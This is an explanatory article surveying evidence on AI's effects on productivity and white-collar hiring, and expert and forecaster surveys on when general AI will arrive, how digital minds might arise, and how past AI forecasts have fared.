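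Furman's estimates depend on what would have happened to investment and share prices without AI, which nobody can observe. Both effects would be the same for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless. A benefit from using AI should appear as higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". GDP would miss part of the benefit in any case. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that anyone could read for free would add almost nothing to GDP.

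The change in employment is large, but its cause is unclear. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the gap came from companies not hiring people rather than from layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause.

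Comparing employment with its earlier trend can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The decline also began a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few companies had had time to reorganise their work around it, so AI is probably not the whole explanation.

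A comparison within companies is more informative. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After allowing for changes that affected each company as a whole, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed ones. High interest rates should hurt a company's young accountants and young salespeople alike, so they don't easily explain the gap. A slump in one occupation, such as programming, could still explain part of it.

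The fall in hiring and the small gain in productivity can both be real. If a company uses AI for work it used to give new graduates, and saves only a little money by doing so, the graduates lose a great deal but total output hardly changes.

### Constraints that moved

Knowledge and reasoning were the main constraint on solving open problems in mathematics, where people had already stated the questions and a computer could often check the answers. AI removed much of that constraint, and progress now depends on people having time to understand the results and decide what is worth asking next. Writing code was a smaller constraint in programming. Once it took much less effort, the need to review the code and find users for the product limited further progress.

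Reasoning limited the first 18 months of rentosertib's development, but the pace of the rest will depend on how quickly patients' lungs respond. National income combines thousands of such processes, so AI's total effect would be small if most of them resemble drug development more than mathematics. It would also be small if companies have only started to reorganise, as factory owners had when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. Software releases could help distinguish these explanations. If the obstacle is slow reorganisation, releases should start to catch up with coding activity over the next few years, even without better models.

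## Surveys and forecasts of how general AI will arise and what will follow

Researchers can measure only AI that already exists. To study general AI, they have surveyed experts and forecasters, usually about when it will arrive and sometimes about what it will change. Very few surveys cover whether people will make a thinking machine on purpose. Caviola and Saad's comes closest, though its question is about subjective experience rather than ability.

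### Conscious machines, on purpose or by accident

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They asked what share of the digital minds existing ten years after the first one would have been created by humans who intended to create digital minds. The median of the 52 answers was 37%, but few answers were close to it. One large group put the share at or near zero, another near 100%, and a smaller group at about half.

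Participants who expected mostly deliberate creation thought that once researchers understand what produces experience, they will produce it when they want to. Some customers may want companions that really feel something. Other participants thought experience might arise as a side effect of building systems for other purposes, perhaps without the developers noticing. If conscious and unconscious systems behave identically, a company has little reason to aim for a conscious one. Developers who doubt that machines can be conscious, or who dislike the ethical problems that would follow, may avoid trying.

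Both sets of reasons could be right at different times. Suppose companies make a million conscious machines by accident before anyone notices, and then make nine million on purpose. The correct answer to the question would be 90%, even though the first digital mind was an accident. Some participants also pointed out that AI systems might create digital minds themselves. The question's wording would group minds that an AI made deliberately with accidents, because no human intended either.

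Participants also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median probability for any kind of digital mind by then was only 40%. The assumption probably lowered the deliberate share because it ruled out the first digital mind being a simulated brain, which would have to be created deliberately.

Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and most participants had some connection to communities that take conscious AI seriously. This clearly affected some answers. The seven professional forecasters gave a median of 15% for digital minds by 2040, while the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists both gave about 50%. The direction of the bias is less clear for the answers about intention, since someone who takes digital minds seriously could belong to any of the three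 groups.

### Whether current methods are enough

No comparable survey covers whether general ability will be intended, but several cover whether developers can achieve it by continuing as they are. The answer affects how general AI would arise. If more data and chips are enough, a company could reach it while scaling up a product for some other reason. If current methods lack something, someone has to find what is missing, most likely people who are looking for it.

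The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists gaps the report's panel saw in AI systems, including weak long-term planning, no continuous learning and poor causal reasoning.

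The 76% may describe fewer than 475 people, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% chose the topic of robots and other AI with bodies. About two thirds of the sample worked in universities. Later progress has not settled who was right, because developers scaled up their models and also trained them differently, with far more reinforcement learning. That change could be seen as the same approach on a larger scale, as an optimist might argue, or as the ingredient a sceptic thought was missing.

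A newer survey suggests that researchers can believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it will come soon. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, these groups make up 68 people. Since 54 of the 103 said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, at least 19 people must have held both views. With a sample this small, each percentage could easily be off by several points.

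Researchers' forecasts also seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Company staff have better information because they see unreleased models. But people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to join a company trying to build it, so the difference may have existed before they saw those models.

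### Dates and definitions

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys on timing. It asks researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. The date was about 2060 in the 2022 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that it fell to 2047 in the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. That survey and Elon University's 2023 canvassing of technology experts about life with AI in 2040 are now mainly of historical interest, since they came before reasoning models.

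AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. The forecast date had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places it sampled.

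Forecasters who used all their information would not keep revising in the same direction. If they expected the next survey to give an earlier date, they would give that date now. One revision could be chance, but three in a row, adding up to 19 years, suggest that researchers have reacted too slowly to progress.

The same 2024 survey shows how much forecasts depend on wording. AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation. The gap therefore can't reflect a consistent belief about machines. Perhaps people think of priests and childminders when asked about "every occupation", but of things a computer might do when asked about "every task". AI Impacts was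 unsure why the gap was so large, though it thought differences in definition and wording explained part of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it used a much more exact definition. A commercially available AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

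The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such an AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance under that assumption has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts gave 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so on a straight line between the two, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The same calculation gives about a 20% overall chance by 2039.

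Other forecasters give much earlier dates for different events. Caviola and Saad report that on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for the first public announcement of a general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder" instead of AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The most confident of these forecasts is "AGI 2027", from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which Lee (2026) discusses in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

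| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | Someone publicly announces the first general AI | 2033 |
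| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would give up its programmers before its AI | 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", without a definition | 2027 |

Lee objects that nobody will be able to score the last forecast. By the loosest definitions of AGI, it has already come true, since more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI existed in 2026. LEAP's definition would require a machine that could replace excellent lawyers, accountants and managers at a reasonable price. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He sensibly counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them come true, but that rule can't be applied to a forecast with no conditions to check.

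Survey writers can also misread their own questions. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. But someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The report restored the original wording after a blogger called titotal helped to point out the problem, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

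### From electricity to an economy that doubles every month

LEAP measures expected effects on statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026, the experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. The superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Both groups had raised their estimates over the previous nine months, while the public's had hardly changed.

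The experts therefore see about a one in three chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is higher than the roughly 20% chance they seem to give AGI by then. Averages and medians from different questions can't be combined exactly, but many of the experts seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of LEAP's definition of AGI. This is reasonable, since a system that did 80% of office work would not meet the definition but would still transform offices.

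Some forecasts predict a much larger change than electricity brought. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the world economy might come to double every month or so. By rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial age. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 67 times faster again. If a third shift sped up growth by a factor in that range, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

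Hanson expected the change to come from simulated human brains that employers could copy, which would let the workforce grow as fast as people could make computers. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year, an increase that would take today's rich countries more than three centuries at 2.5% a year. American output per person grew only about 2% a year while electricity spread, so a level 8 technology is compatible with ordinary growth.

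Hanson's argument extrapolates from only two events, and the figures for the first are very uncertain. It also requires every bottleneck in production to speed up together, including mines, power stations and computer factories. But past experience alone doesn't refute it, because a forecaster in 1700 who relied on the previous 5,000 years would have ruled out industrial growth.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and academic partners surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 very accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The resulting paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found that the experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

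Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely highly capable AI is or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that growth will be 2% a year without such AI. Two economists agree that there is a 30% chance of getting it, but one thinks growth would then be 3% and the other 10%, so their average forecasts are 2.3% and 4.4%. Another two agree that growth would be 4% with such AI but put the chance of getting it at 20% and 60%, so their average forecasts are 2.4% and 3.2%. If real economists are more like the first pair, telling them exactly when general AI will arrive would not resolve most of their disagreement.

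Survey answers about AI's dangers depend on the question as much as answers about dates do. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. But when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. These answers don't contradict each other, because someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe may still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

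### How the forecasts have fared so far

AI has improved so quickly that many recent forecasts can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

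Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most people on the LEAP panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

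Some forecasts went out of date almost at once. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time the tasks take human experts. In an April and May 2026 survey, LEAP asked how long these tasks would be by the end of the year, and all three groups gave median answers between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

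Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. Todd reports that the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of those experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd reports that AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. In November, after Todd had written, Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. Todd had thought there was a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

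The researchers in the 2024 survey also got the order wrong. They expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, twelve years before they expected the mathematics. The mathematics came first, and the same models still struggle with much ordinary work. The mathematics forecast was 28 years too late, but moving all the forecasts for general AI 28 years earlier wouldn't correct them, because progress has been much faster than experts expected in some areas and probably not in others.

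Not every forecast underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored survey forecasts of benchmark results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters were far off only on computer security and were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Todd's 32% for a year later was lower than their forecast for 2025. The people in this survey may simply have followed AI more closely than most of the LEAP panel did, but their results show that the progress could be foreseen one year ahead.

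It is also too early to conclude that company leaders are the best forecasters. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will do well whenever progress is rapid, but would have done badly had it stalled. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier contest in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts predicted risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters often start from the past rate of change. That usually works, but it fails when a trend speeds up, as Todd thinks AI progress did after 2024. He blames his own errors partly on having guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

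Todd's misses are less independent than they look, because mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue all rise when models improve. A forecaster who misjudges model progress will be wrong about all three. Ten such misses may therefore provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on national income or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues that people in the industry were correct to predict that AI would improve very fast, but that this makes the absence of disruption more puzzling. Their accuracy about AI's progress doesn't mean they are also right about its social effects.

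The correct forecasts of "no large effect yet" don't help much in choosing between theories. Someone who expects explosive growth in 2035 and someone who thinks it will never happen would both have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. They disagree about what happens after AI can do most office work, which nobody has been able to test yet. Revenue comes closer to a test, because it shows that customers are adopting AI faster than forecasters expected. But revenue of $100 billion a year is still well under 1% of American national income.

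Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that within about five years computers would read medical scans so well that radiologists would no longer be needed. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which he gave two reasons for his mistake. First, cheaper scans lead hospitals to do more of them. If AI lets a radiologist read twice as many scans and doctors order twice as many, hospitals need the same number of radiologists. Second, he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to anyone. He now thinks the prediction was "way early", and that AI is beginning to take over the reading of scans.
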